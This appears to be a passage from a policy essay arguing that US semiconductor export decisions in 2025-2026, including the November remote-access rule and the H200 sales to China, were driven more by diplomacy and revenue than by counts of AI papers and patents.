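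The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, explains most clearly why the government cares about computing power. Developers can use large amounts of it to train and run advanced models, which the agency expects to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because the agency doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. The distinction depends on what people use the chips for, regardless of a country's research ranking.

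The agency's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also describes the United States as the global leader in "super intelligence", the term an executive order has substituted for "AI". A reader who knew only the paper and patent totals would not have expected the United States to be called the leader.

Official reasons don't reveal everything that influenced a decision. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule and helped write it, so the Commerce agency's text may not reflect every discussion behind it. Counts could also have influenced the rules indirectly, by adding urgency to talk of an AI race.

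The influence of Huang's statistics is just as hard to establish. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met separately with President Trump and Republican senators on 3 December 2025, with chip sales to China among the issues. Later that month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Huang may well have helped bring this about. But the decision also followed Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping, where the two leaders discussed chip purchases, and the payment gave the government its own reason to allow the sales.

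The timing of the rules is further evidence against a large role for the counts. The government relaxed its policy on H200s in January 2026 and tightened its policy on remote access in November. China was far ahead in AI papers and patents throughout those ten months. A steady lead can't explain why policy loosened and then tightened. The summit, the promised revenue and the reports of diverted chips fit the dates much better.
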